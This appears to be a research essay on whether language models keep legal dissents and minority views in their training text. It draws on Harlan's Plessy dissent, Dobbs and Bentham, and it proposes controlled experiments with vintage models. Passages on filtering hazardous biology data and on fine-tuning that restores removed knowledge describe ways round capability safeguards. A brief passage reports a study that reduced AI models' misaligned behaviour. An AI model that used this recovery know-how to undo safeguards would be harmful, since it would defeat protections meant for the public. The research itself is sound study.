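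*Bowers* and *Lawrence* come closest to a later majority adopting a recorded dissent. Kennedy's majority opinion in *Lawrence* quotes two propositions from Stevens's 1986 dissent in *Bowers* and expressly adopts them. The first is that a majority's traditional belief that a practice is immoral is not a sufficient reason for a law against it, just as tradition could not save the bans on interracial marriage. The second is that the Constitution's protection of liberty covers the intimate choices of unmarried as well as married people. Harry Blackmun wrote the principal dissent in *Bowers*, but Kennedy took this reasoning from Stevens's shorter one.

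Still, the surrounding law had changed by 2003. Kennedy noted that the number of states with sodomy laws had fallen from 25 to 13. Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote in *Bowers*, had said after he retired that he had probably made a mistake. Stevens was also still on the Court, so even in this case the dissent did not depend on later judges rediscovering it.

Louis Brandeis dissented in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), in which the Court upheld a bootlegger's conviction on evidence from a warrantless police wiretap. He argued that the Constitution protects privacy. Brandeis died in 1941, and the Court did not fully accept his view of wiretaps until the 1960s, when Potter Stewart wrote that the Fourth Amendment protects "people, not places". The New Republic counts only a handful of such "prophetic" dissents.

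The winning side can also use a dissent against its author. When the Court struck down part of the federal Defense of Marriage Act in 2013, Scalia angrily predicted in dissent that the reasoning would lead to same-sex marriage everywhere, and he described how lawyers would argue for it. The New Republic recounts that the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups began suing the next day and that one court after another ruled for them. The Supreme Court did the same in 2015. The groups would surely have sued anyway, but they could now cite a version of their argument written by a Justice.

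### Bentham's unpublished essay

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, wrote an essay around 1785 arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. He considered the harms people usually claimed it did, such as weakening men, reducing the population or depriving women of husbands, and found none of these claims convincing. He thought the real motive for punishment was disgust, and that disgust at other people's pleasures did not justify hanging them. He knew that publishing the essay could ruin him, and he never published it.

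England and Wales ended the death penalty for sodomy in 1861 and decriminalized private sex between men over 21 in 1967. C. K. Ogden printed extracts from Bentham's later notes on the subject in 1931, but Bentham's essay itself was first published in 1978, eleven years after decriminalization, by Louis Crompton in the *Journal of Homosexuality*.

The reformers did not need Bentham's essay. In 1957 the Wolfenden committee, whose report led to the 1967 Act, argued that private morality is not the law's business, which is close to Bentham's conclusion. Its members could find similar reasoning in Mill's *On Liberty*, which had been in print for almost a century. This history fits well with Mill's expectation that people will rediscover a true opinion. France decriminalised sex between men in 1791, six years after Bentham wrote, and no French legislator could have read the essay.

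Bentham's unpublished argument is an extreme case, and English law might have changed sooner if he had printed it. He was famous by the time he died in 1832, but reformers in 1861 did not know the argument existed, so they could not quote it as Marshall's lawyers quoted Harlan.

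## Whether the view comes from the training text or the prompt

Dierking and colleagues got their one-sided models to take the opposing side again, but every prompt in that test described that side. A model that argues for a position described in its prompt may be drawing on dissenters in its training text. It may also be building a case from the prompt's wording and general knowledge, as a good debater does with an unfamiliar motion, and the two kinds of answer can look alike.

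Suppose a user writes that some rabbis wanted people to lie down for the evening Shema because of the words "when you lie down", and asks the model to defend them. The model can take Beit Shammai's ruling and its scriptural proof from the prompt, even if neither was in its training text. If the user asks only what Beit Shammai held about posture, the prompt doesn't contain the answer. But a model that had learned only that the school was strict could still guess correctly by picking the more demanding posture.

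To separate these explanations, researchers need two models that differ only in whether the view was in the corpus, and they need to give both the same prompt:

contribution of the corpus = score of the model that saw the view − score of the model that did not

Anything the second model can do must come from the prompt, from general knowledge or from luck. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to keep knowledge of a hazardous area of biology out of openly released models, so they filtered documents about it out of the corpus and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models had little knowledge of the area and did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects, but they could use the missing information when the prompt supplied it. A model trained on no dissents could likewise use a description of one in its prompt.

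### Removing a topic and trying to restore it

Fine-tuning raises the same doubt, because the examples may teach the view. One test is to count how many examples the model needs before it expresses the view. If a few are enough, the model had presumably learned most of the material already.

Studies of removed topics partly support this. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two models that did badly on a topic for different reasons. One had learned the topic before later training suppressed it, and it returned to the level of an ordinary model after 50 steps of fine-tuning, or 13 million tokens, on the topic. The other had never seen the material because a strict filter had removed it from the corpus, and it needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, which usually undoes suppression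 after training within a few hundred steps.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found much faster recovery. They removed the documents that were most medical, a fifth of the corpus by length, and trained models of up to a billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on medical research papers. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the whole corpus. This was roughly 900 times less than in *Beyond Data Filtering*, though the topics, models and training settings all differ. The filtered models had still read plenty of biology, which probably sped up their recovery. Glarou and Jaggi also trained a version to predict medical text badly while it learned everything else normally, and it needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered one.

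The amount of fine-tuning needed to recover material therefore depends both on whether the training text included it and on the rest of the training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a single fine-tuning step recovers data that was entirely excluded from training.

This weakens one of the better pieces of evidence for latent capacity, that four labels seemed enough to draw out what Mahbub and colleagues' model had already learned about Nigerian opinion. The model may have been trained on very little text by Nigerians and still have learned enough about similar countries for four labels to improve its predictions. Only a control model trained without Nigerian text could show how much of the gain came from Nigerian sources.

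### Steering a model that has read disapproved text

The closest published experiment to what this question needs is about rude text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts from none to 25%. They then prompted the models to write respectfully and avoid toxic content, and a separate program scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 100. The two columns of scores come from two standard sets of test prompts.

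| Corpus and prompt | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus, no instruction | 41.4 | 31.2 |
| Clean corpus, told to avoid toxic text | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| 10% from 4chan, no instruction | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| 10% from 4chan, told to avoid toxic text | 29.1 | 24.8 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model by default, but less toxic when both were told not to be. On the second test, the instruction barely changed the clean model's score but cut the 4chan-trained model's by about 21 points. Both models got the same instruction, so the difference must come from the corpus. Steering the models' internal states directly, without a prompt, gave the same pattern. The weakest steering lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score to 36.3 and the 4chan-trained model's to 16.3.

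Li and colleagues explain this with a much smaller model built for the purpose. A network has to represent more concepts than it has room to keep separate, so some share internal directions. When they trained the small model on little data for one pattern, that pattern's direction overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as they added data. Steering along an overlapping direction also disturbs the other concepts that share it. If moral views behave like this, a model whose training text rarely includes a dissent may learn something about it and still be hard to steer towards it.

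The experiment is only a partial analogy for dissents. It steered models away from the disapproved text, while someone looking for a dissent wants to steer towards it. Toxicity is also a manner of writing, without reasons that a later court could adopt. The amounts of toxic text were also very large. Ten percent of that corpus is about two billion tokens, more than ten times the length of the parliamentary debates in the vintage corpus that includes them. When toxic text exceeded about 10% of the corpus, the models became harder to steer again. The result does show that leaving disapproved text out of a corpus can make a model less responsive to a prompt about that text.

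The training text also affects default behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding many synthetic documents about well-behaved systems cut the models' scores for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effects without removing them. So a view's share of the training text can still affect an assistant's behaviour after post-training, at least when someone has deliberately increased that share.

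### Models trained only on old text

A modern model is poorly suited to studying Harlan's dissent as a minority view. Most writing about the dissent dates from after *Brown* and praises it, so a modern model has learned it as the view that prevailed. A vintage model learns only from text written before a chosen date. With a cutoff before *Brown*, it would have learned about the dissent from text written while segregation was still the law.

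The largest such model described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes its training data as 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law. The case law probably includes *Plessy* with its dissent. The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on recent web text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from scanned books in Harvard's library. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models by economic historians, with 80 billion tokens of text and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, call this kind of work giving the past a voice. Liu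 (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a smaller model, with 983 million parameters, on 12,262 Chinese books that he selected as composed before 1840.

None of these projects has published a measurement of its model's moral outlook. Levine and colleagues say that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and may offend users. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues describe their model as "one possible 1913 worldview" and give a similar warning. The tests they report are mostly about knowledge and skill, such as whether the model can recall events before its cutoff and is surprised by events after it. Liu's tests also concern events. A model can pass all of these tests whatever its moral views.

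The models trained on old text have also seen some newer text. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the current one has picked up details of the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its makers traced the answer to a periodical that began before 1913, which got through their filter because the filter dated every volume by the year the series began. Such a leak would be especially damaging to a study of Harlan's dissent. The makers add that later social values may also have leaked in, and that these are harder to detect than events because someone has to elicit the model's answers and judge them.

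Liu found at least four whole books from after 1840 in his corpus, along with modern editors' notes, yet none of his tests on the finished model revealed them. A few stray books evidently leave little that such tests can detect. That is reassuring about leaks, but dissents may also amount to a few documents among thousands, so their influence could be just as hard to detect.

Post-training adds another kind of modern influence. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias from the period. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, judge its answers, and fine-tuned talkie again on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and report that a smaller version answered in lists afterwards. The TypewriterLM team was stricter, accepting an example answer only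 if its words, apart from common function words, came from a source passage written before 1913, though Claude wrote many of the questions. The base models, which both teams released, are better suited to studying old moral views.

Filtering and careful post-training cannot change who wrote the training text. For example, the churchgoers who heard Harlan's dissent read aloud in 1911 left far less text than the lawyers who ignored it. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay on the history blog Res Obscura, reports that when 70 separate runs of talkie were asked for their profession, age and home, the personas were overwhelmingly male, many of them in London, with occupations like physician, journalist and gentleman. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models represent the past, makes the same point about the written record and warns that models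 like talkie may still struggle to speak from any specific vantage point.

### What the Time Machine Experiments measured

People have begun to use talkie in moral psychology. For *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 adults in Britain and the United States and randomly assigned each to talkie or to GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants predicted how their model would complete sentences such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household. The model's answer called the conduct good, bad or neither and gave a reason. Before and after this task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good, both today and about a hundred years ago.

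Participants who talked to talkie lowered their average rating of people a hundred years ago from 5.49 to 4.66, while the GPT-5.5 group's average fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. The perceived gap between past and present changed by 0.79 points more with talkie than with GPT-5.5.

The experiment measured what living people believe about the past, and it could not have found a recovered dissent. The researchers sampled many answers from talkie to each sentence, but favored its most frequent position when choosing the answer that participants had to predict. If talkie sometimes defended the married woman's job against the opinion of its time, that answer would normally have been dropped. Yakura and colleagues also caution that the model does not establish what people in 1930 believed, and that it differs from GPT-5.5 in size and style as well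 as in cutoff. They suggest comparing it with its modern twin instead. The discarded answers would be the interesting ones for a study of dissent. The poll questions behind the sentences, the earliest from 1936, would give a rough idea of how large the minority was.

### When the losing side has most of the speeches

Testing whether a vintage model keeps a minority view requires knowing that the view was in the minority in the training text, because a law can exclude a position that most of the surviving speeches support.

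The British Parliament's debates on women's suffrage are an example. Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, searched Hansard, the record of those debates, for House of Commons speeches on the subject and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort them by the side they took. On a sample of 300 speeches, 83% of its labels matched those that two human readers had agreed on. The percentages leave out speeches with a mixed position.

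| Period | Against women's political rights | For | Relevant speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1870 | 46% | 54% | 39 |
| 1870–1899 | 35% | 53% | 452 |
| 1900–1918 | 27% | 64% | 964 |
| 1919–1928 | 15% | 75% | 374 |

Women over 30 who met a property qualification got the vote in 1918, and women got it on the same terms as men in 1928. For about half a century before 1918, more than half the relevant speeches supported women's suffrage. Khursheed and colleagues infer that opponents had a rhetorical influence out of proportion to their numbers. That is possible, but the balance of speeches may not match the balance of votes, because people who want a law changed have more reason to speak about it than people who are content with it. The search also finds only speeches that use its keywords.

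The consequence for a language model is the same either way, because it learns from how often people wrote something, and the law affects it only through what people wrote about the law. A model trained on these speeches alone would tend to favour women's suffrage by default in 1913, five years before Parliament did. That should not count as recovering a dissent. Hansard makes up only 0.36% of TypewriterLM's corpus, so the model's default on suffrage would depend on the books, and those may be mostly against it.

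The speeches also help show whether a model has recovered the view from its training text. About a fifth of the speeches in favour of women's suffrage contained sexist ideas, most of them flattering to women. Sir George Bowyer, who supported votes for women in 1867, thought it would be indecorous for them to appear at the public hustings and wanted them to use voting papers instead. A model that defends women's suffrage partly in such terms is probably drawing on its old training text. If it argues only from equal rights, it could have taken its case from the prompt or from a leak.

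### A proposed experiment

Researchers could train two base models of the same design on equal amounts of text from before 1931, though no published study appears to have done this. One corpus would include Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* and any text that quoted or discussed it. The other would replace all of that with other legal writing of the same length. Removing only the dissent would not be enough, because newspapers reprinted it and the majority's admirers argued with it.

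Comparing small models trained on different corpora takes little computing. Liu trained three models of 294 million parameters on corpora that ended at different dates, each in about four hours on a single processor. Adding the later court records to the corpus made the model assign noticeably higher probability to text about events after 1840. The same design would work for a dissent, although a small model may fail to retain rare text that a large one would.

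Each prompt would be the opening of a passage for the model to continue, and both models would get three of them:

- **Default:** the start of an article about a state law that separates railway passengers by race, with no author and no hint of a side.
- **Named:** a heading that says Justice Harlan is dissenting in the Louisiana railway case, with nothing about his view.
- **Described:** the same heading, followed by a sentence saying that he thinks no law may take account of a citizen's race.

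The researchers would collect several hundred continuations of each prompt. Readers who don't know which model wrote a continuation would record the side it takes and, more importantly, its reasons. Harlan's arguments about the public highway, the badge of servitude and the Chinese passenger appear in none of the prompts. The last is especially good evidence that a model is drawing on the training text, because Harlan's admirers usually leave it out. The control model matters most for the named prompt, since the word "dissenting" alone is enough to make a model oppose the law.

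The researchers would then fine-tune both models on the same few passages, five at first and then twenty and fifty. The passages should defend equal rights on another subject, as Harlan's 1883 dissent about inns and theatres does, so that they don't contain the answer. They should also be missing from both corpora, so that neither model has already read them. The coherence method could be a further test without examples, though it tends to favor the prevailing view.

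| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| The named prompt brings out Harlan's position and reasons from the model that saw the dissent, but not from the control | The corpus preserved the view, and a prompt can reach it |
| The named prompt fails with both models, but the one that saw the dissent needs far fewer passages than the control | The corpus left a trace that only fine-tuning reaches |
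| Both models need about the same number of passages | Fine-tuning taught the view |
| Both models argue the position equally well, and only when the prompt describes it | The prompt supplied the view |
| Both models give the position and most of the reasons without a description | Other text was enough to rebuild the view, much as Mill expected people to rediscover a true opinion |

The default prompt would instead test whether one judge's opinion changes what a model writes when nobody asks for that opinion. It probably doesn't, but that result would leave open whether the model has a latent capacity to express the view.

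The researchers should repeat each run rather than compare a single pair of models, since chance differences between runs could be as large as the effect of one opinion. They should also vary how often the dissent appears, from a single copy to several thousand, because a model that keeps a view it has seen thousands of times might not keep one it has seen twice.

An easier check is to prompt talkie's base model with only Bentham's name and the subject of sex between men. Nobody had printed Bentham's essay on the subject, or the extracts from his later notes, by talkie's cutoff. If the model produced his particular arguments, it would have to be rebuilding them from his other works or from other writers, unless later text had leaked into its training data. The modern twin's training data could include the essay. The two training sets differ in far more than one essay, so the comparison could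 only be rough.

The last step would be to post-train both models and give them the prompts again. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) finds that post-training can amplify an imbalance of opinion, and that some kinds of post-training make an existing preference hard to remove. One-sided training has made models much less steerable. If the model that saw the dissent then lost its advantage over the control, and a little further training restored it, post-training would have hidden the view. If the advantage never came back, post-training would probably have destroyed the view.

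## Who may revive a dissent, and which one

If the proposed experiment showed that Harlan's name in a prompt was enough to make a model produce his reasons, his view would be available much as Beit Shammai's rulings are to anyone who opens the Mishnah. Someone with the authority to change a rule would still have to act on it, and would need a reason to choose Harlan's dissent over the thousands of others in the model's training data.

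### What a court can do that a prompt cannot

A court's power to revive a dissent depends on its rank. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) states the rules of precedent in formal logic and gives some courts the power to overrule others. A court without this power can't undo an earlier decision by deciding a similar case differently. The rabbis' rule about the greater court also limited who could overturn a decision. In the US Supreme Court, overruling requires a real dispute, argument from both sides, a majority of the Justices and a published opinion.

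Legislators can revive a dissent too. Canellos's *When dissents become doctrine* gives the example of the Court's 1895 decision striking down the federal income tax. Harlan warned in dissent that the government might one day need the tax to pay for a war. A young congressman later read those passages aloud in the House of Representatives, and in 1913 the Sixteenth Amendment overruled the decision.

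Anyone with access to a language model can prompt it to argue for a dissent. Fine-tuning takes more money and skill, but no public authority has to approve it. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher and news company, retrained a freely available Qwen model, partly to align it with the company's own values. The final training run cost less than $450,000, though the whole project cost about $40 million. On the company's own test of political neutrality, the model's score rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Most readers would probably welcome that change, but a company could use the same methods to push a model towards one side.

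| Act | Who may do it | Procedure | Record | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling a decision | A majority of the Supreme Court | A real case, argument and a vote | Published reasons, with any dissents | Binds all lower courts |
| Amending the Constitution | Congress and the states | Votes by large majorities | Public debates and a public text | Binds the Court as well |
| Prompting a model | Any user | None | Often only a private conversation | Changes the answers in that conversation |
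| Fine-tuning a model | Anyone who controls the weights | Whatever the developer chooses | Whatever the developer publishes | Changes that model's answers for all its users |

Prompting or fine-tuning a model changes a norm only if people take up the result. If a lawyer puts a model's argument in her brief and five Justices accept it, the Court has changed the law, just as it would have if she had found the argument in a library. She would have used the model roughly as Marshall used Harlan's printed opinion.

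A widely used model might still shift opinion by giving many people the same answer, even if no one decided that it should. When the Court revives one dissent, the Justices who disagree can publish a dissent of their own. A developer who changes a model's default answers doesn't have to publish the answers it trained the model to avoid, or the objections of employees who thought the change was wrong.

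### *Dobbs* and the dissents in *Roe*

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the Constitution protects a woman's decision to end a pregnancy. Byron White and William Rehnquist dissented. White found nothing in the Constitution's text or history to support the ruling, called it an exercise of "raw judicial power", and would have left the question to voters and legislatures. Rehnquist argued that the right was not rooted in the nation's traditions because most states had restricted abortion for at least a century. He counted at least 36 state and territorial laws limiting abortion by 1868, when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment.

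Five Justices overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Samuel Alito's majority opinion cites White's dissent repeatedly, according to Canellos. It also makes a historical argument much like Rehnquist's, that 28 of the 37 states in 1868 made abortion a crime at every stage of pregnancy.

People who see this as vindication think White and Rehnquist were right about the limits of a judge's power. They argue that the Constitution doesn't mention abortion, that the country's history doesn't protect it, and that the seven Justices in the *Roe* majority took a deeply contested moral question away from the public. Some supporters of legal abortion agreed with part of this. The legal scholar John Hart Ely, for example, wrote in 1973 that *Roe* was bad constitutional law.

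People who see *Dobbs* as regression think the Court took away a right that women had relied on for almost fifty years. Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan wrote in their joint dissent that the decision curtailed women's "status as free and equal citizens". They also objected to defining rights as they were understood in 1868, because women had no vote on the Fourteenth Amendment. Canellos thinks they were writing for a future Court that might protect abortion under the guarantee of equal treatment, which *Roe* had not rested on.

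The two sides also disagree about *Brown*. The majority compared *Roe* to *Plessy* and argued that a sufficiently bad decision should be overruled even if nothing has changed since. The dissenters replied that *Brown* had responded to a new understanding of the facts, whereas only the Court's membership had changed since it reaffirmed *Roe* in 1992. The dissenters describe the *Brown* opinion more accurately, since it cited modern psychological research. But few people would say that *Plessy* should have stood if that research had come out differently, which supports the majority's argument.

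White's dissent and the joint dissent are now equally easy to find. Keeping both on record lets a later Court revive either one, but doesn't help it choose well between them.

### Prevailing and being right

One objection to praising recorded dissents is that people assume a dissent was right because it later prevailed. They remember Harlan because his side won, then treat his fame as proof that dissenters see further than majorities. Canellos comes close to this when he writes that Harlan's dissents prevailed "simply because they were more persuasive", although *Brown* had many other causes.

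Stephen Field's dissent in the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873) shows why a dissent's later success should not be taken as proof that it was right. Louisiana had given one company a monopoly on slaughterhouses in New Orleans, and the Court upheld it, five to four. Field argued that the Fourteenth Amendment protects a right to work. According to Reason's *At SCOTUS, Today's Dissent Can Become Tomorrow's Majority Opinion*, some courts soon treated his dissent almost as law. In 1886 a federal court in California cited it to strike down a Stockton ordinance intended to drive out Chinese laundries. About a decade later the Supreme Court began to protect liberty of contract, as Field had wanted, and in 1937 it stopped. If prevailing meant being right, Field would have been wrong in 1873, right for about forty years, and wrong again after 1937. The article, from a libertarian magazine, presents Field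 as right all along and as an influence on later decisions on contraception and gay rights.

O'Connor's undue burden proposal also began in a dissent, became law, and was later overruled. The estimate that about 3% of dissents prevail therefore does not measure how many were correct. A similar count through 2022 would include White and Rehnquist, as well as Stevens, among the dissenters who prevailed.

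The way a dissent came to prevail can still be weak evidence about its merits. Black and Douglas changed their minds about the flag salute after seeing what their first decision led to, and that is harder to explain away than a change of judges. By the time of *Dobbs*, nobody from the *Roe* Court remained, and three of the five Justices who overruled *Roe* had joined since 2017. But nobody from the *Plessy* Court remained when *Brown* was decided in 1954 either, so a change of judges doesn't show that the new ruling is wrong.

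### Reasons for choosing one dissent over another

One possible test is whether a dissent is consistent with principles people already accept. Harlan's dissent does well on this test because his opponents also claimed to believe in equality before the law, and he could argue that segregation contradicted it. But accepted principles conflict. The *Dobbs* majority relied on the principle that elected legislatures settle what the Constitution leaves open, while the dissenters relied on women's liberty and equality. Accepted principles can also be bad. Harlan's disparaging passage on the Chinese fitted the law of 1896 well. A later reader therefore has to choose among a dissenter's arguments rather than adopt the whole opinion.

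The testimony of the people a rule affects can expose what its makers have missed. The *Plessy* majority thought that Black people had chosen to see an insult in separate cars, and might have learned something by asking them. Beit Shammai argued from the half-freed slave's situation, though the Mishnah doesn't record anything the slave said. But segregation affected white passengers too, and many would have testified for it, so somebody has to decide how much each group's testimony counts. In the abortion dispute, people disagree even about who is affected. Opponents of abortion count the fetus, which cannot testify, and women disagree with one another.

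Mill would have judged an opinion by how well it survives open argument. He thought we can trust our beliefs only if everyone is free to try to prove them wrong. This test requires both time and a fair debate. *Roe* survived 49 years of open attack before it fell, and it isn't clear whether its survival or its fall should count for more. Segregation lasted 58 years after *Plessy*, but Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting for much of that time, so its survival shows little about its merits. The test works best against views whose defenders have to silence their critics.

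Harlan's central argument does well on all three tests, but the tests don't settle the dispute over *Dobbs*, largely because each side can reject the other's starting point. A model could help people apply the tests by finding neglected dissents and stating the arguments for each, but its preference among those dissents would be a product of its training.

### Whether models can tell which opinion lost

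Rabbi Judah's use of the record depends on knowing that an opinion lost. Much more may have been written about a defeated rule than about the rule that replaced it, so a language model may learn the defeated rule better. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), which concerns legal search systems, warns that a system can't distinguish a valid norm from one that is merely common in its corpus unless it represents legal validity.

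*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found errors that fit this worry. It tested three assistants, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, on Indian contract law. They were 80% to 100% accurate on two groups of questions about settled doctrine. On ten questions about changes to the law around 2018, they got seven, six and five right, often reasoning as if the old law still applied. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the errors suggest that models can retain an old rule without retaining the fact that it was replaced.

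*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) is the most direct study of overruling. It used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. Five models were given the full text of the later decision, which contained the information they needed, and asked which case or cases it had overruled. An answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73.3% of the time and GPT-5 71.2%, while none of the other three exceeded 33.5%.

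The two best models did worse on older decisions:

| Date of the later decision | Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 65% | 35% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 72% | 54% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 75% | 82% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training text that is mostly modern. Earlier Justices may also have announced overrulings less plainly, and the earliest group is small.

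When asked whether the later of two named cases had overruled the earlier, GPT-5 correctly said yes 75.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 42.4% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" in 131 cases. Both were always right when the question reversed the two cases, but a model can get that question right just by comparing the dates. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

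*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested finer distinctions on 239 citations in which a later court discussed an earlier case, using labels from an expert's study of commercial citation services. The models read the relevant paragraphs and chose among five labels, such as "invalidated" and "criticized or questioned". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79.1% of the time, but always choosing the most common label, "limited or distinguished", would have been right about 65% of the time. Gemini identified 21 of the 30 invalidated cases.

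According to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), several models also rejected valid citations when the cited case appeared in a passage that criticized or distinguished another case.

Searching for the answer doesn't always help. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) contains 6,294 claims about Supreme Court law in everyday language, each marked as supported, refuted or overruled. GPT-4o, an older model, did worse on them with unrestricted web search than without it, partly because it retrieved irrelevant cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an audit of commercial research tools, found an answer that relied on a Missouri law and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) rules out searching all case law, largely because the results might include overturned decisions.

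An incomplete set of labels may be worse than none. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards, which are often replaced by newer versions. Models checked answers that cited a replaced standard, and could see the titles, dates and summaries of both versions. In one condition they also received a status record that was missing the entry for the replacement and so listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each model caught.

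| Model | Documents only | With the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three models, but false alarms also returned. Standards are simpler than law, and the faulty record was in the prompt, not the training text. Even so, the result suggests that labelling only some losing opinions is risky, because readers and models may take the unlabelled ones to be good law.

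There is much less work on dissents themselves. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) trained older models to sort 19,927 New Mexico opinions, about half of them dissents, into dissents and majority opinions. But dissents often contain a phrase like "I respectfully dissent", so a program could sort many correctly without knowing what the disagreement was about or whether the law later changed.

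A harder test would remove such phrases and ask which of two opposing opinions had won. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) has 500 suitable questions drawn from federal appeals that split two to one, so each has a majority opinion and a dissent. Researchers could also ask about the law at different dates, since Harlan's view of segregated transport lost in 1896 but was close to the law by the end of 1956, after the Court had barred segregation on buses. They should also include questions about dissents that never existed. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) suggests asking why Ginsburg dissented from the decision on same-sex marriage, when she actually joined the majority.

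### Training data that keeps disagreement

Developers can also keep disagreement in the data they use to train models. Many dataset creators ask several people to label each item, then keep only the majority's label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes two alternatives. A model can learn to predict what share of people chose each label, or to predict each person's label separately.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares all three methods on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If two chose "hate speech" and one chose "offensive", the usual method records only "hate speech", while the second records two thirds "hate speech" and one third "offensive". The third method trains a separate output for each of the 106 people who labelled at least 50 of the training posts, so the model can learn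 that one of them consistently applies a different standard.

Some of these methods also predict better. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped people who tended to agree and modelled each group. This did better than modelling either the majority or each person separately, and it took less computing than modelling each person. *What Majority Labels Hide* also describes jury learning, in which a model predicts the verdict of a panel of annotators. Changing the panel can change the verdict, as new appointments can on a court, but here the user chooses the members.

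Proportions preserve the size of a minority but not who belongs to it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equal groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still correctly predicts that half the population prefers A, but it is badly wrong about both groups. Separate outputs for each person avoid this problem for the people in the dataset, though they don't show how well those people represent anyone else.

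Three labels per post are also too few to catch rare views reliably. If 5% of possible annotators hold a view, a random group of three will include at least one of them only about 14% of the time. The view must also fit one of the available labels, so an annotator who thinks a post is offensive but justified has no way to record that it is justified.

These methods mostly record votes, whereas a dissent also gives reasons. Such a dataset is like a report that the Court decided *Plessy* by seven votes to one, perhaps naming Harlan but omitting his opinion. A later reader could tell that the question was open to dispute, as a rabbinic court could from a lone opinion, but not what the dissenter thought the majority had got wrong. Developers could ask annotators to explain their choices and keep the explanations, especially those from the losing side. They would also need to record the result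 of each vote, or a model trained on the explanations might learn the arguments without learning which side had lost.
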